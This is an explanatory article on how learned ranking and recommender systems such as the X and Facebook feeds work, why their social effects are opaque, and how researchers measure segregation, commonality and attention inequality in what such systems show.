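# Measuring the Social Effects of Opaque Learned Algorithms

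## How learned ranking systems work and why their effects are hard to see

A learned ranking system is software that orders or selects items for each person, using a model fitted to records of past behaviour. Such systems are used for social media feeds, film recommendations, shopping suggestions and online adverts. The company that runs the system gives it an objective, which is a quantity to increase, such as clicks or minutes watched. Nobody specifies in advance who will see what, or what they will do as a result. Chatbots compose text instead of ranking it, but they raise a similar difficulty because their developers also train them towards narrow targets.

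Amazon launched the first widely known large-scale recommender in the late 1990s, and Netflix followed in 2000. Social media companies adopted the technique only in the 2010s, according to Arvind Narayanan's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023). In 2010 Facebook still ordered its feed with a formula handwritten by its engineers. The formula combined the user's closeness to the poster, a fixed weight for the type of item and the item's age, so anyone who had it could tell whether photos would rank above text. By 2018 a learned model did most of this work. Engineers no longer decided whether photos ranked above text, because the model learned this from data, separately for each user.

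### One ranking decision

When someone opens the For You feed on X, formerly Twitter, the system loads their recent likes, replies and shares, then gathers candidate posts from two places, according to the description that X (2026) published with the feed's code. One is a store of recent posts from accounts the person follows. The other is a search across everybody else's posts. For that search, a model turns the user and each post into lists of numbers of the same length, multiplies the user's list by each post's list entry by entry, and adds up the products. The posts with the highest totals become candidates. Filters then remove duplicates, old posts, posts the person has already seen and posts by authors they have blocked.

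Platforms gather candidates first because running their best model on every post for every user would take too much computation. A faster method cuts the pool down, typically to a few hundred posts, and a post that misses this cut never gets a ranking score.

Next, a more elaborate model predicts how the person would respond to each remaining post. X uses a transformer, the type of neural network behind modern chatbots, and it produces fifteen probabilities per post. They cover liking, replying, reposting, lingering and following the author, and also hostile responses such as muting, blocking and reporting. The system multiplies each probability by a weight and adds the results:

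score = Σ (weight of action × predicted probability of action)

Hostile actions carry negative weights. Changing the weights can reverse the order of two posts even when the predictions stay the same. In Facebook's 2018 formula, which Narayanan pieced together from leaked documents and company statements, a reshare counted 30 times as much as a like. In a hypothetical example, the model gives one post a 10% chance of a like and a 0.1% chance of a reshare, and gives a second post 4% and 0.4%. If a like is worth 1 and a reshare 30, the first post scores 0.10 + 0.03 = 0.13 and the second 0.04 + 0.12 = 0.16, so the second ranks higher. In 2020 Facebook cut the reshare weight to 1.5. With that weight, the scores are about 0.10 and 0.05, so the first post ranks higher.

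X then lowers the scores of authors who appear repeatedly, sorts the list, takes the top posts, runs a last set of filters and blends in adverts. The person scrolls, pausing at some posts and ignoring others. The platform logs these responses and trains later versions of the model on them. This creates a feedback loop in which the system's outputs change the behaviour it is later trained on.

Other platforms use a similar sequence. *DRanker* (2026) describes the Disney+ homepage, where a retrieval system selects candidate films and series, and a ranking model predicts whether the viewer will engage with each and for how long. Engineers retrain the ranking model frequently during the week on hundreds of millions of samples from several months of viewing. *E2E-GRec* (2025) describes a typical industrial pipeline with a further stage, which reorders the ranked list for diversity, fairness and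 revenue. Some newer designs merge the stages. *Gryphon-v2* (2026) replaces them with one model, but still combines that model's separate predictions using fixed weights.

The log is indirect evidence of what people want. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) notes that most of it consists of implicit signals, such as purchases, searches and time spent on an item, because explicit ratings are scarce by comparison. Narayanan estimates that someone who watches TikTok for an hour a day over four years leaves a record on more than half a million videos. People also pay more attention to items near the top of a list, so a click on the first item partly reflects the position the system gave it. Engineers try to separate the effect of position from the person's interest in the item, with imperfect results.

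### Score, exposure and social output

This process produces scores, exposure, and social output. A score is a number attached to one item for one person at one moment, and it is the only one of the three that the objective determines. Exposure is the set of items a person was shown. Social output is the combined result of those exposures across people and time: who sees what, what they then do or believe, and how groups come to differ.

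Companies use engagement as a proxy for their larger aims, which include revenue, loyal users and sometimes civic goals. They do this because, as Narayanan points out, there is no good way to connect a choice about one post to its long-term consequences, whereas engagement can be measured immediately for every post.

A post's score does not directly determine how many people see it. In 2023 Twitter's formula multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by between two and four. Narayanan explains in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* (2023) that reach also depends on how users respond to a post and how the system responds to them. The boost could therefore have increased reach by less than twofold or more than fourfold, and only Twitter could know, and only if it had run an experiment to measure it. In a toy simulation from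 his earlier essay, a 10% cut in the chance that users see a post in their feeds barely changed how far it spread through a network, but a 20% cut shrank its reach tenfold. He made up the network, so the particular figures mean little, but the simulation shows why nobody can infer a post's reach from its score.

Exposure also depends on parts of the platform outside the ranking model. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *The Myth of the Algorithm* lists search, suggestions of accounts to follow, content moderation, business rules and the network of who follows whom. An account that the platform suggested often last year has more followers this year, and it keeps that extra reach even if a user switches to a chronological feed. This complicates measures of amplification, which is the extra reach an item gets under ranking compared with a stated baseline. The usual baseline is a chronological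 feed, which already reflects past suggestions.

The step from exposure to social effects is even harder to trace. Facebook introduced the 2018 formula, under the name "meaningful social interactions", to show people more from friends and family and less from media and brands. In 2019 the company realised that viral posts were much more likely to contain misinformation and other harmful material. Content that provoked outrage was gaining reach. Facebook then cut the weight on reshares, but comments kept by far the heaviest weight of any interaction, and divisive posts reliably attract comments. Narayanan thinks this change may have backfired too, though he acknowledges that nobody outside the company can be sure without more internal documents. The formula had terms for reshares and comments but none for division, so its divisive effect depended on how users and publishers behaved.

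Some Netflix users complained that the service seemed to match thumbnails to their race, for instance by showing Black viewers a picture of two minor Black characters to advertise a film. The company answered that it does not ask for anyone's race. Both could be right, because viewing habits differ somewhat between groups, and a model fitted to those habits can reconstruct something close to race without any label for it. If groups then see different material, the result is information segregation, which researchers measure with indices borrowed from the study of residential neighbourhoods.

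### Three forms of opacity

A system is opaque when the people it affects, or the people who built it, cannot tell how or why it produces its outputs. The sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished three forms of opacity in *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016). The first is deliberate secrecy, where a company or state withholds how the system works to protect a business or to stop people gaming the system. The second is lack of technical skill, since most people could not read the code if they had it. The third comes from the scale and mathematics of machine learning, and it remains even when the code is disclosed to people who can read it.

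Burrell used a spam filter to show the difference. A simple filter has a list of words, each with a weight set by training. It adds up the weights of the words that occur in an email and marks the email as spam if the total passes a threshold. In an invented example, "click" has a weight of 0.5, "guarantee" 0.4, "dollar" 0.3 and "meeting" −0.6, and the threshold is 0.8. An email with the first three words totals 1.2 and goes to the spam folder. Adding "meeting" lowers the total to 0.6, so the email gets through. Anyone could check this sum, but it is not the kind of reason a person might give, such as that a stranger is promising a fortune in exchange for bank details. With thousands of words, each contributing a little, and weights that change at every retraining, the sum can still be checked, but nobody can hold it in mind as an explanation.

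Burrell's other example was a neural network that recognizes handwritten digits. Its inputs are the brightness values of pixels rather than readable words, and intermediate units combine these values before the network outputs a digit. A person explaining how to tell an 8 from a 7 would mention closed loops and a horizontal bar. The trained units do not divide the task this way, and the network can be right nearly every time without containing anything that corresponds to a loop.

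Learned ranking systems are as hard for their developers to interpret as they are for outsiders, because training sets the numbers rather than an engineer. During the Netflix Prize, a public contest that began in 2006 to predict film ratings, the leading entrants used matrix factorisation, which infers hidden attributes of films from who liked what. The method could rediscover genres, but it labelled them with arbitrary identifiers, so someone had to guess that attribute 17, say, was comedy. X says it has removed every hand-engineered feature from its ranking, which simplifies the engineering but leaves fewer parts whose purpose an engineer could state. Gizmodo concluded from leaked documents that Facebook's own employees saw ranking as too complex and incomprehensible to get right. This is a journalist's summary of an internal argument in which staff disagreed, but it suggests that access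 to the code had not settled the matter for the people who had it.

Narayanan partly disagrees with this account. He thinks recommendation algorithms are simple to understand in outline, since they rely on how similar users responded to similar posts. He finds the feedback loop between people and ranking obscure, and in his view researchers are not close to being able to observe and explain it in full. If he is right, better methods for looking inside a neural network would not solve this problem. Even if researchers fully understood the model, they would not know its social effects, because those also depend on how users behave.

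### Does inscrutability prevent evaluation?

Kroll (2018), in *The Fallacy of Inscrutability*, calls the usual complaint about black boxes a category error. He argues that people build software for a purpose and must have had grounds for deciding it was good enough to use, which others can examine without tracing its calculations. In a footnote responding to Burrell, he grants that complexity may well produce inscrutability but argues that this too is a choice, since aviation systems are complex and still come with robust guarantees.

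Kroll distinguishes two routes to understanding. Intensional understanding starts from the design, including what the builders wanted, which alternatives they rejected and how they tested the result. Extensional understanding starts from behaviour, by recording inputs, outputs and outcomes, as an algorithm audit does. In his advertising example, it is hard to say why a particular advert reached a particular person at a particular time, but companies spend heavily on these systems because they judge from metrics such as the click-through rate that the money is well spent. They have evaluated the system for their own purposes, and Kroll regards the lack of an explanation for a single advert as a design choice. He also imagines a lending model that has learned to favour well-dressed borrowers. Even if dress correlated strongly with repayment, a reviewer could reject the model simply because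 nice clothes do not make anyone creditworthy. Kroll calls it malpractice for builders to apply learning techniques to data without asking what the result should capture.

He concedes that audits may not uncover a mechanism, that it can be hard to know at the design stage how a system will interact with the world, and that good audit data achieves nothing if the responsible authorities ignore it.

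*Enchanted Determinism* (Campolo and Crawford, 2020) raises a related suspicion, that calling algorithms mysterious is convenient for the people who make them. The title refers to the practice of describing deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks) as magical and beyond present science, yet also as reliably accurate about people. One of the paper's cases is a 2018 study by Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski, who trained a classifier on photographs from a dating site. It identified men's sexual orientation correctly 81% of the time, against 61% for human judges. Wang and Kosinski struggled to explain the result and suggested that faces contain information the human brain cannot perceive. Campolo and Crawford object that accuracy had displaced explanation and drawn attention away from how the data was produced and whether anyone should build such a classifier. When harm follows,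 the makers can ask "how could we have known?" This is a strong point about rhetoric and responsibility, but it does not establish that an explanation was available, and Campolo and Crawford accept that experts often lack one.

Facebook's experience with its 2018 formula only partly supports Kroll's argument. The company had a stated purpose, looked at outcomes, and knew within about a year that something had gone wrong, without an explanation of the network's internal workings. But that did not tell its engineers which change would fix the problem. Kroll's comparison with aircraft has a similar weakness. An aircraft designer can write down a property that must always hold, for example that moving a control always moves a certain surface on the wing. To do the same for a feed, somebody would have to say, in measurable terms, which social outputs are acceptable. Kroll himself calls the translation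 of human values into engineering requirements an open problem. Where nobody has attempted it, a feed is judged "fit for purpose" only by whether it produces engagement.

### What, why and what next

Much of the disagreement eases when people distinguish between knowing what a system does, knowing why it does it, and predicting what it will do next. Each requires different evidence, and having one does not guarantee the others.

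A 2021 study by Twitter's own researchers compared the reach of elected officials' posts in the ranked and chronological timelines in seven countries. Twitter wrote that the study identified what was happening, which was that ranking amplified certain political content. Establishing why was "significantly more difficult", because the pattern came from the interaction between people and the platform. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* examined possible reasons using data from after Elon Musk bought the company. Right-leaning accounts again reached wider audiences in the ranked feed, but their advantage seemed to come less from their politics than from posting more agitating content and receiving attention from Musk. These are correlations, so they narrow down the cause without proving it. The distinction still matters for any remedy, since correcting for political lean would leave in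 place a system that rewards agitation.

A ranking model predicts clicks without explaining why people click. Hofman, Sharma and Watts observe in *Prediction and explanation in social systems* (2017) that social scientists, by contrast, have tended to seek causal explanations without checking whether they predict anything. They also argue that researchers need to work out the limits of prediction in complex social systems. Single items may be hard to predict. When Travis Martin and colleagues tried in 2016 to forecast how many retweets a tweet would get, their best model explained no more than half of the variation, and it was hardly better than a model that didn't use the tweet's content. Narayanan, who reports the result, adds that users on most platforms engage with fewer than 1% of the posts recommended to them, though the systems are accurate in the aggregate. A company may therefore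 forecast next week's total engagement quite well but have little idea which post will become popular.

Ranking systems also change after they are studied. Twitter's measurements covered posts from April to August 2020, and the feed now runs on a different model with different inputs. How much of the 2020 pattern we should expect in the current feed depends on what caused the pattern, and the measurements alone could not establish the cause.

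## Turning social effects into quantities

Measuring how strongly a recommender divides its audience requires choosing which people to compare, which items count as the same content, what baseline to use and what period to cover. Reasonable people make these choices differently and get different numbers from the same logs.

### Groups, content, baseline and time span

Platforms often don't know their users' race, gender or age, and some avoid collecting such data for legal or privacy reasons. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) add that race and gender are contested categories whose meaning varies between cultures and over time. They prefer people's descriptions of themselves to guesses based on other data.

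If researchers infer an author's gender from word choice, and the ranking model also responds to word choice, the inferred gender will correlate with the ranking even if the author's real gender does not. Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences*, avoided this problem by using 10,000 Twitter posts from 1,000 people who had reported their demographics in a survey. Three large language models repeatedly picked ten posts to recommend from pools of 100. Even when the models saw only the text, the share of posts written by people aged 65 and over was 3.5 percentage points higher among the recommended posts than among the rest. The share written by people aged 25 to 34 was 2.7 points lower among the recommended posts.

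These figures depend on the baseline. News and social concerns were the topic of 15.3% of posts by authors aged 18 to 24 and 48.7% of posts by those aged 65 and over. All three models favoured that topic, so older authors would have gained even if the models responded to no other sign of age. When Pagan and colleagues adjusted for topic, length, tone and similar features, the typical demographic association shrank by about a third. The unadjusted figure measures who gets seen, while the adjusted one comes closer to measuring whether similar posts fare equally well whoever wrote them, and a platform could do well on one measure and badly on the other.

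Measured overlap depends just as much on the size of the content unit. If one group reads only left-wing outlets and another only right-wing ones, they overlap completely when the unit is "news" and not at all when the unit is the outlet. When the unit is a single post, even two people with identical tastes may share very little, because there are so many posts to choose from.

An audit can miss part of a system's effect if it compares feeds over too short a time span. Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi (2023), in *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems*, found that three-quarters of the content in their volunteers' feeds was less than twelve hours old. They combined two weeks of feeds and compared them with everything published by the accounts the volunteers followed. Comparing each session's feed only with the posts available at that moment would have hidden the system's preference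 for recent posts, because the baseline would have had the same skew.

### Whether a number tracks the thing it names

Social scientists use the term "construct" for an abstraction that nobody can observe directly, such as division, intelligence or social class. They call the procedure that turns a construct into a number its operationalisation. Construct validity is how well the resulting numbers track the construct. Jacobs and Wallach brought this idea to the study of algorithms because, they argue, many of the harms that researchers had blamed on biased software come from a mismatch between a construct and its operationalisation.

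American hospitals used a model to choose patients for extra care. The construct was medical need, which the model operationalised as future cost. Black patients tended to have less access to care, so they had cost less in the past than equally ill white patients. Only 18% of the patients the model selected were Black. Better cost predictions would not have fixed this, because cost was the wrong thing to predict. Platforms make a similar substitution when they infer attention from predicted click-through rates, which *Measurement as governance in and for responsible AI* (2021) gives as an example of an easily overlooked operationalisation.

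Jacobs and Wallach distinguish validity from reliability. A measure is reliable if it gives similar results when the construct has not changed. A New York teacher with 26 years' experience scored 6 out of 100 on a model of teacher effectiveness one year and 96 the next. His teaching probably did not change that much, so the score was unreliable. But a reliable score can still be invalid, just as a clock that is always an hour slow gives consistent but wrong times.

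They list seven aspects of validity, and an index of audience division could fail on any of them:

- Face validity: the scores should look plausible. An index that rates two groups with nothing in common as well mixed fails at once.
- Content validity: the index should cover what people mean by division, with the right ingredients combined in the right way. This is hard when people mean different things by the word.
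- Convergent validity: it should roughly agree with established measures of the same thing.
- Discriminant validity: it should not mostly track something else, such as how much time each group spends online.
- Predictive validity: it should help to predict related facts that did not go into it, for instance whether members of the two groups can name the same news stories.
- Hypothesis validity: it should bear out what researchers already have good reason to believe about division.
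- Consequential validity: someone should ask what happens when people act on the score, including whether companies start to manage the number instead of the problem.

An index can be more or less valid, and it can be valid for one purpose but not another. Some disputes about measures are also disputes about values, such as Jacobs and Wallach's example of whether an algorithm should treat similar individuals alike or treat groups alike. More careful mathematics cannot settle this question, and presenting it as a technical one shuts out people who have a stake in the answer.

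Chatbots make the problem harder because they compose new text. *Position* (Wallach, Desai et al., 2025) extends the approach to generative AI with a four-level framework. Researchers start with the background concept, which is everything people might mean by a term, and narrow it to an explicit definition. They then build instruments, such as classifiers or instructions for human raters, and apply them to get measurements.

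Wallach and colleagues use text that demeans social groups as their running example. The definition might name particular groups and particular patterns, such as comparing people to animals or to a disease. Raters count each pattern in each output and add up the counts. Disabled people might then object that the definition leaves out calling them "inspirational", or an audit might find a bug in the instrument that drops one pattern from the total. Separating faults in the definition from faults in the instrument lets people who cannot read code argue about the definition. According to Wallach and colleagues, machine-learning researchers often go straight from a vague idea to a benchmark without defining the idea first. They also point out that a chatbot's evaluators must choose which outputs to sample, and from what population, before they can say how far a result generalises. A low count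 of demeaning text on polite test questions might be weak evidence of what the chatbot writes for other users.

### Indices of information segregation

In 1988 the sociologists Douglas Massey and Nancy Denton reviewed about 19 indices of residential segregation and argued that they measured five different dimensions of it. According to the U.S. Census Bureau, they tested this on 1980 census data for American metropolitan areas and found that each index correlated with one of five underlying factors. *On Quantifying Knowledge Segregation in Society* (Chakraborty, Ali and colleagues, 2017) applied the five dimensions to information, replacing neighbourhoods with topics or sources.

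| Dimension | In a city | In information |
|---|---|---|
| Evenness | A group is spread proportionately across neighbourhoods | A group gets information from all units, not just a few |
| Joint exposure | Two groups live in the same neighbourhoods | Two groups get the same units |
| Concentration | A group occupies little physical space | A group gets units that cover few topics |
| Centralisation | A group lives near the city centre | A group gets units near the centre of the information space |
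| Clustering | A group's neighbourhoods adjoin one another | A group's units resemble one another |

Some of these carry over better than others. To measure clustering, someone has to define a distance between topics. Centralisation requires a centre, and Chakraborty and colleagues accept that an information space may not have one.

Users also differ from residents in that they can belong to several units at once, such as music genres. The indices account for this with fractional personhood, which divides each person equally among the units they use. Someone who listens only to country counts as 1 in country, while someone who also listens to hip-hop counts as ½ in each.

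Joint exposure between groups A and B is then

joint exposure = Σ (a_i / a_total) × (b_i / total_i)

where a_i and b_i are the personhoods that each group has in unit i, a_total is the size of group A, and total_i is everyone's personhood in unit i. It is the chance that a randomly chosen member of A, placed in one of their units, would find a member of B if they picked someone there at random. Suppose each group has 100 listeners, with A split 80/20 between country and hip-hop and B split 20/80. Each genre has a total of 100, so joint exposure is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32. If both groups split 50/50 it would be 0.5, and if they had no genre in common it would be 0.

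The maximum is 0.5 only because the groups are equal in size. If B made up a tenth of the audience, perfect mixing would give 0.1. A large group therefore tends to have higher joint exposure with every other group, so raw scores for groups of different sizes are not comparable.

Fractional personhood also discards information about individuals. Group A's 80/20 split could mean that 80 people hear only country and 20 hear only hip-hop, or that 60 hear only country and 40 hear both, since each of those 40 counts as half a listener to each genre. The index is the same in both cases, although nobody hears both genres in the first. The method also counts someone who played one hip-hop song and a thousand country songs as half a listener to each genre.

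The evenness index needs a correction before anyone uses it. Chakraborty and colleagues define it as 1 minus a Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality, and print it as

evenness = 1 − (Σ Σ |a_i − a_j|) / (2 × a_total × others_total)

where the sums run over all pairs of units and others_total is the number of people outside the group. Take 100 people who hear only country, and 100 others who hear only hip-hop. The difference between 100 and 0 counts twice, so the numerator is 200 and the denominator is 20,000. Evenness comes out at 0.99, nearly the maximum, for a group confined to a single genre. With raw counts, the numerator is in people and the denominator in people squared, so the score approaches 1 for any large population.

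The index that Massey and Denton used compares a group's share of each neighbourhood and gives more weight to larger neighbourhoods, as the U.S. Census Bureau's *Measures of Residential Segregation* explains. In the same notation it is

Gini = (Σ Σ total_i × total_j × |a_i / total_i − a_j / total_j|) / (2 × a_total × others_total)

The denominator matches the printed one, which suggests that the printed numerator omits the weights by mistake. The fully separated listeners now have a Gini of 20,000 / 20,000 = 1 and an evenness of 0. The 80/20 groups have a Gini of 0.6 and an evenness of 0.4.

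This version measures evenness relative to other people, as the encyclopedia entry *Segregation Indices* describes it. If both groups split 80/20 in favour of country, evenness is a perfect 1, because country is the more popular genre overall. To measure how evenly one group spreads its own listening, a researcher would instead divide Σ Σ |a_i − a_j| by 2 × (number of units − 1) × a_total. That gives an evenness of 0.4 whether or not the other group shares the preference. Chakraborty and colleagues describe their index in words as this second kind, so anyone reusing it should say which version they mean.

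They tried the indices on American Facebook users by collecting news pages, sorting 400 of them into five political categories, and using Facebook's advertising tool to see who followed them. Hispanic users had the most even access across the political range and Asian Americans the least. Among political groups, conservatives had the most even access and very conservative users the least. With follower counts in the millions, the printed formula would have given every group a value of almost exactly 1, so the published differences presumably came from a different version of the formula.

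The political result has another weakness, because the researchers classified each page by the politics of its followers and then measured how followers with different politics divided among the pages. A page counted as very conservative because very conservative people followed it, so some segregation was built into the categories. The comparison by race has less of this problem. Both comparisons use the pages people followed, which may be quite different from what Facebook showed them.

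### Commonality

*Measuring Commonality in Recommendation of Cultural Content* (Ferraro, Diaz and colleagues, 2022) measures whether a whole population gets to know the same culture, whereas segregation indices compare groups. The aim comes from public broadcasters, which try to offer everyone a shared and varied range of programmes. Editors choose categories worth promoting, such as films by women, and commonality is the probability that every user becomes familiar with a category.

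The calculation begins with one user reading down a ranked list. After each item there is a fixed chance that the user stops. Familiarity is the share of the category's items that the user has seen by then, averaged over all possible stopping points:

familiarity = Σ p(i) × R(i), with p(i) = (1 − γ) × γ^(i−1)

Here p(i) is the probability of stopping at rank i, R(i) is the share of the category that appears in the top i places, and γ, between 0 and 1, sets the user's patience. Suppose a category has two films, at ranks 1 and 3, and γ is 0.5. The user stops at rank 1 half the time and at rank 2 a quarter of the time, and in both cases has seen half of the category. The remaining quarter of the time, they see all of it. Familiarity is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.625.

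Commonality multiplies these values across all users:

commonality = familiarity of user 1 × familiarity of user 2 × … × familiarity of user m

If three users each have a familiarity of 0.9, the product is 0.729. If one user's familiarity drops to 0, the product is also 0, although the average is still 0.6. Ferraro and colleagues chose multiplication because an average would let a system make up for neglecting some users by serving others twice as well.

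However, the product becomes tiny in large populations. If 6,040 users each had a familiarity of 0.99, commonality would be about 4 × 10⁻²⁷. The number is useful only for ranking systems that serve the same people, and even then a single user with an odd list can decide the ranking.

Ferraro and colleagues tested the metric on MovieLens, a public set of about a million ratings of 3,900 films by 6,040 users. They compared some twenty recommenders on categories including films by women, independent films and films from several non-Western regions. They measured accuracy with NDCG (normalised discounted cumulative gain), which is high when films that a user rated well appear near the top of that user's list. The rank correlation between commonality and NDCG was −0.45, so if we ignore ties, the two measures ranked roughly 72% of recommender pairs in opposite orders. The most accurate recommender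 had very low commonality, while one that ordered films at random had comparatively high commonality.

The researchers found no significant correlation between commonality and the two fairness metrics they tried. They concluded that commonality captures something the existing metrics do not, but with only about twenty systems, they could easily have missed a moderate correlation.

The conflict with accuracy looks weaker in later work. *Commonality in Recommender Systems* (Ferraro, Ferreira and colleagues, 2023) changed how categories were combined, because one category with a much larger value could dominate the average. It ranked the systems within each category and added up the ranks. On the film data, the correlation between commonality and NDCG went from −0.45 to −0.21. The correlation was 0.07 for books and 0.45 for music, so in music the more accurate recommenders tended to have higher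 commonality. Commonality also correlated with a different fairness metric at 0.72 for films, and with a measure of variety within each list at 0.73 to 0.85 across all three domains. The 2022 result therefore depended a good deal on the dataset, the averaging method and the choice of metrics for comparison.

These tests compared metrics with one another and did not involve anyone watching the recommended films. The familiarity formula assumes that everyone starts with the same background, sees one list and reads it from the top regardless of interest, which helps to explain why random lists score well. The 2023 paper acknowledges that there is no later outcome against which to validate the metric. In Jacobs and Wallach's terms, its predictive validity is unknown. Establishing it would require checking whether people served by a high-commonality system come to know the promoted works, and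 whether that strengthens the sense of shared citizenship that motivated the metric.

### Inequality between authors

Another family of measures uses no groups or categories. Lazovich, Belli and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Disparate Outcomes of Content Recommendation Algorithms with Distributional Inequality Metrics*, measured inequality of attention on Twitter the way economists measure inequality of income. Most of them worked at the company, so they had its internal logs. They counted the views, likes, reposts and other responses received by more than 100 million authors who posted in August 2021. A view meant that at least half of a post was on screen for at least half a second.

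They calculated the Gini index, which adds up the differences between every pair of authors and scales the total to run from 0 for perfect equality towards 1 for complete concentration:

Gini = (Σ Σ |V_i − V_j|) / (2 × K × Σ V_i)

where V_i is the attention that author i received and K is the number of authors. If one author in ten got everything, the index would be 0.9. On Twitter it was above 0.95 for every type of response, and the top 1% of authors received more than 70% of each. Quote posts, in which a reader shares a post with a comment added, were the most unequal. The ratios that economists often use to compare rich and poor mostly failed, because the bottom 20% of authors had received none of most types of response and the ratio would have required dividing by zero. Lazovich and colleagues ended up favouring the top 1% share, since it is stable and anyone can understand it.

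The researchers also split views by how each post reached the reader. Views were distributed less equally among authors for recommended posts from accounts the reader did not follow than for posts from followed accounts. The gap was widest among authors with few followers and almost disappeared among those with very many. This suggests that recommendations from unfollowed accounts are worth examining, but the researchers could not separate the algorithm's influence from that of the follower network's structure.

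A Gini of 0.95 does not show how much inequality the ranking caused, because some people post constantly and others hardly ever. Bouchaud and colleagues calculated a baseline for 463 volunteers in their audit. Among the accounts each volunteer followed, the average Gini was 0.72 for posts published and 0.83 for posts that appeared on the volunteer's screen. The feed was more concentrated than the posts published, but much of the concentration was already present in those posts. The volunteers were self-selected and used Twitter on a desktop computer, so the size of the increase may differ for other users. The figures are also not comparable with Lazovich's, which cover all authors at once rather than the accounts one person follows.

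Inequality metrics do not depend on who is at the top. If every woman on a platform swapped audiences with a man, the Gini index would not change. Ghosh, Lazovich and colleagues (2024), in *Reducing Population-level Inequality Can Improve Demographic Group*, nevertheless recommend such metrics as a possible proxy for average gaps between groups when those gaps can't be measured directly, but warn about the worst case. *Fairness through Experimentation* (2020) describes a related use at LinkedIn, which calculates inequality in its product experiments to catch unintended consequences.

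Inequality measures also ignore who is watching, so inequality and segregation can move in opposite directions. Suppose two authors each get 100 views, from two separate groups of viewers. Inequality between the authors is zero and segregation is complete. If the platform then shows everyone only the first author, segregation disappears and inequality reaches its maximum. A company that tracked only one of these numbers could report an improvement while the other got worse.

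### Taste and steering

None of these indices can show why groups see different things. The country and hip-hop listeners with a joint exposure of 0.32 may have searched for exactly what they heard, or the recommender may have widened a slight difference between the groups. The index would be the same in both cases, although a company would probably defend the first as good service and critics would object to the second.

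A baseline can help separate the effect of ranking from the effect of listeners' own choices. Suppose the same listeners would have had a joint exposure of 0.40 from a plain chronological list of the artists they follow. Ranking would then account for the fall from 0.40 to 0.32, and the listeners' choice of artists for the fall from 0.50 to 0.40. Bouchaud and colleagues used this logic when they treated the accounts people follow as a record of their choices. It doesn't work for recommendations from accounts that people don't follow, which made up about 37% of their volunteers' feeds, because there is no obvious neutral pool to compare those with. Platforms also suggest accounts to follow, so people's choices of whom to follow don't reflect taste alone.

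The experiment by Pagan and colleagues, by contrast, had no audience. The models chose posts without any record of what a reader had clicked, so readers' tastes could not explain the models' preference for older authors. But for the same reason, the experiment cannot show how such a preference would combine with real readers' choices. Researchers who have applied segregation indices to recommendations crawled from a film site, or used paired adverts for albums to study how audiences divide, also face the question of what people would have chosen for themselves.

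Even a clean separation would not show whether steering people back together is a good idea. Chakraborty and colleagues describe two competing theories of how opinions polarise. In one, people become more extreme by talking to those who agree with them, and in the other, by meeting opposing views and rejecting them. If the second is right, higher joint exposure could come with more hostility. Chakraborty and colleagues sidestep the dispute by arguing that people should have access to the same information even if they draw different conclusions from it. This is a reasonable goal, but it means their index measures access rather than polarisation.

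Over a long enough period, a listener's taste also becomes hard to separate from the recommender's steering. A listener with no interest in hip-hop may hear it in recommendations for a year, come to like it and begin to search for it. Researchers who studied her first month would attribute the hip-hop to the recommender, while those who began in the second year would conclude that she was getting the music she asked for.

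## What developers measure inside the company

A company can distinguish users' own tastes from the recommender's influence better than an outsider can, because it can change the recommender for randomly chosen users and leave it unchanged for everyone else. Developers can therefore measure many effects of their systems, provided that they record the outcome, the effect appears before the test ends, and one user's treatment does not alter another's experience. Social effects often fail to meet at least one of these conditions.

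Companies usually test new versions of an algorithm on old data, try the best ones on a small share of users, then launch the winner and monitor it. *Offline A/B Testing of Slate Recommendation Systems with LLMs* (2025) describes this process as a funnel. Companies use estimates from old data to eliminate most candidates, because a live experiment can take weeks and need millions of users to detect a small effect.

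### Tests on old data

In an offline evaluation, developers hide part of the log of past behaviour, train the model on the rest and check whether it ranks the hidden items highly. If someone watched ten films, the model might train on eight and score well if it places the other two near the top of its list. But the log mostly covers items that people came across under earlier versions of the system, so if the model recommends a film that the person never encountered but would have loved, the recommendation counts as a miss.

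*On the Convergent Validity of Offline Evaluation Designs for Recommender Systems* (Parajuli, Vaez Barenji and Ekstrand, 2026) compares how dozens of recommenders rank in ordinary offline tests with how they rank when tested on much fuller records of what people liked. For films, these records came from 51 MovieLens users who had rated their interest in a large pool of titles. For short videos, they covered 1,411 users' responses to almost all of 3,327 clips.

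On films, when the aim was a good top ten, the best ordinary test had a rank correlation of 0.29 with the fuller one. Ignoring ties, the two tests put a pair of recommenders in the same order about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. On videos, the correlation was negative for every design tried, from −0.17 to −0.59, so the ordinary test tended to rank the worse recommenders higher. The video data lacked a usable time order and recorded watching time instead of ratings, which may explain part of the reversal.

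Companies can check their offline metrics against live results, which academics rarely can. *Identifying Offline Metrics that Predict Online Impact* (2025) did this at the online shop OTTO and found that a combination of two offline metrics was a strong proxy for units sold. A company could look for an offline proxy for information segregation in the same way, but it would first have to measure segregation on the live service.

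### Live tests and interference

In an A/B test, the company gives some randomly chosen users the new version and compares their average outcome with everyone else's. It wants to know the effect of switching all its users, which this comparison measures only if giving one user the new version doesn't affect the others. When it does affect them, this is called interference, and learned ranking systems are prone to it because both versions usually train on the same log.

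Suppose a video platform tests an algorithm that recommends more new videos. Under the old algorithm, new videos make up 10% of viewing. If everyone had the new algorithm, new videos would make up 16%, so the true effect is 6 percentage points. The company gives the new algorithm to half its users, and new videos rise to 15% of their viewing. The old algorithm also learns from these users' clicks which new videos are good and starts recommending them to the other half, the control group, where new videos rise to 12% of viewing. The test therefore shows an effect of 15 − 12 = 3 points, half the true effect.

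In *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*, Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023) found signs of this on a recommender with millions of users. Whole countries received either the existing algorithm or a new one that boosted recent content. Among countries that kept the existing algorithm, engagement with recent content was higher where people's viewing overlapped more with viewing in the countries that received the new one. The researchers acknowledge that this before-and-after correlation is not rigorous proof.

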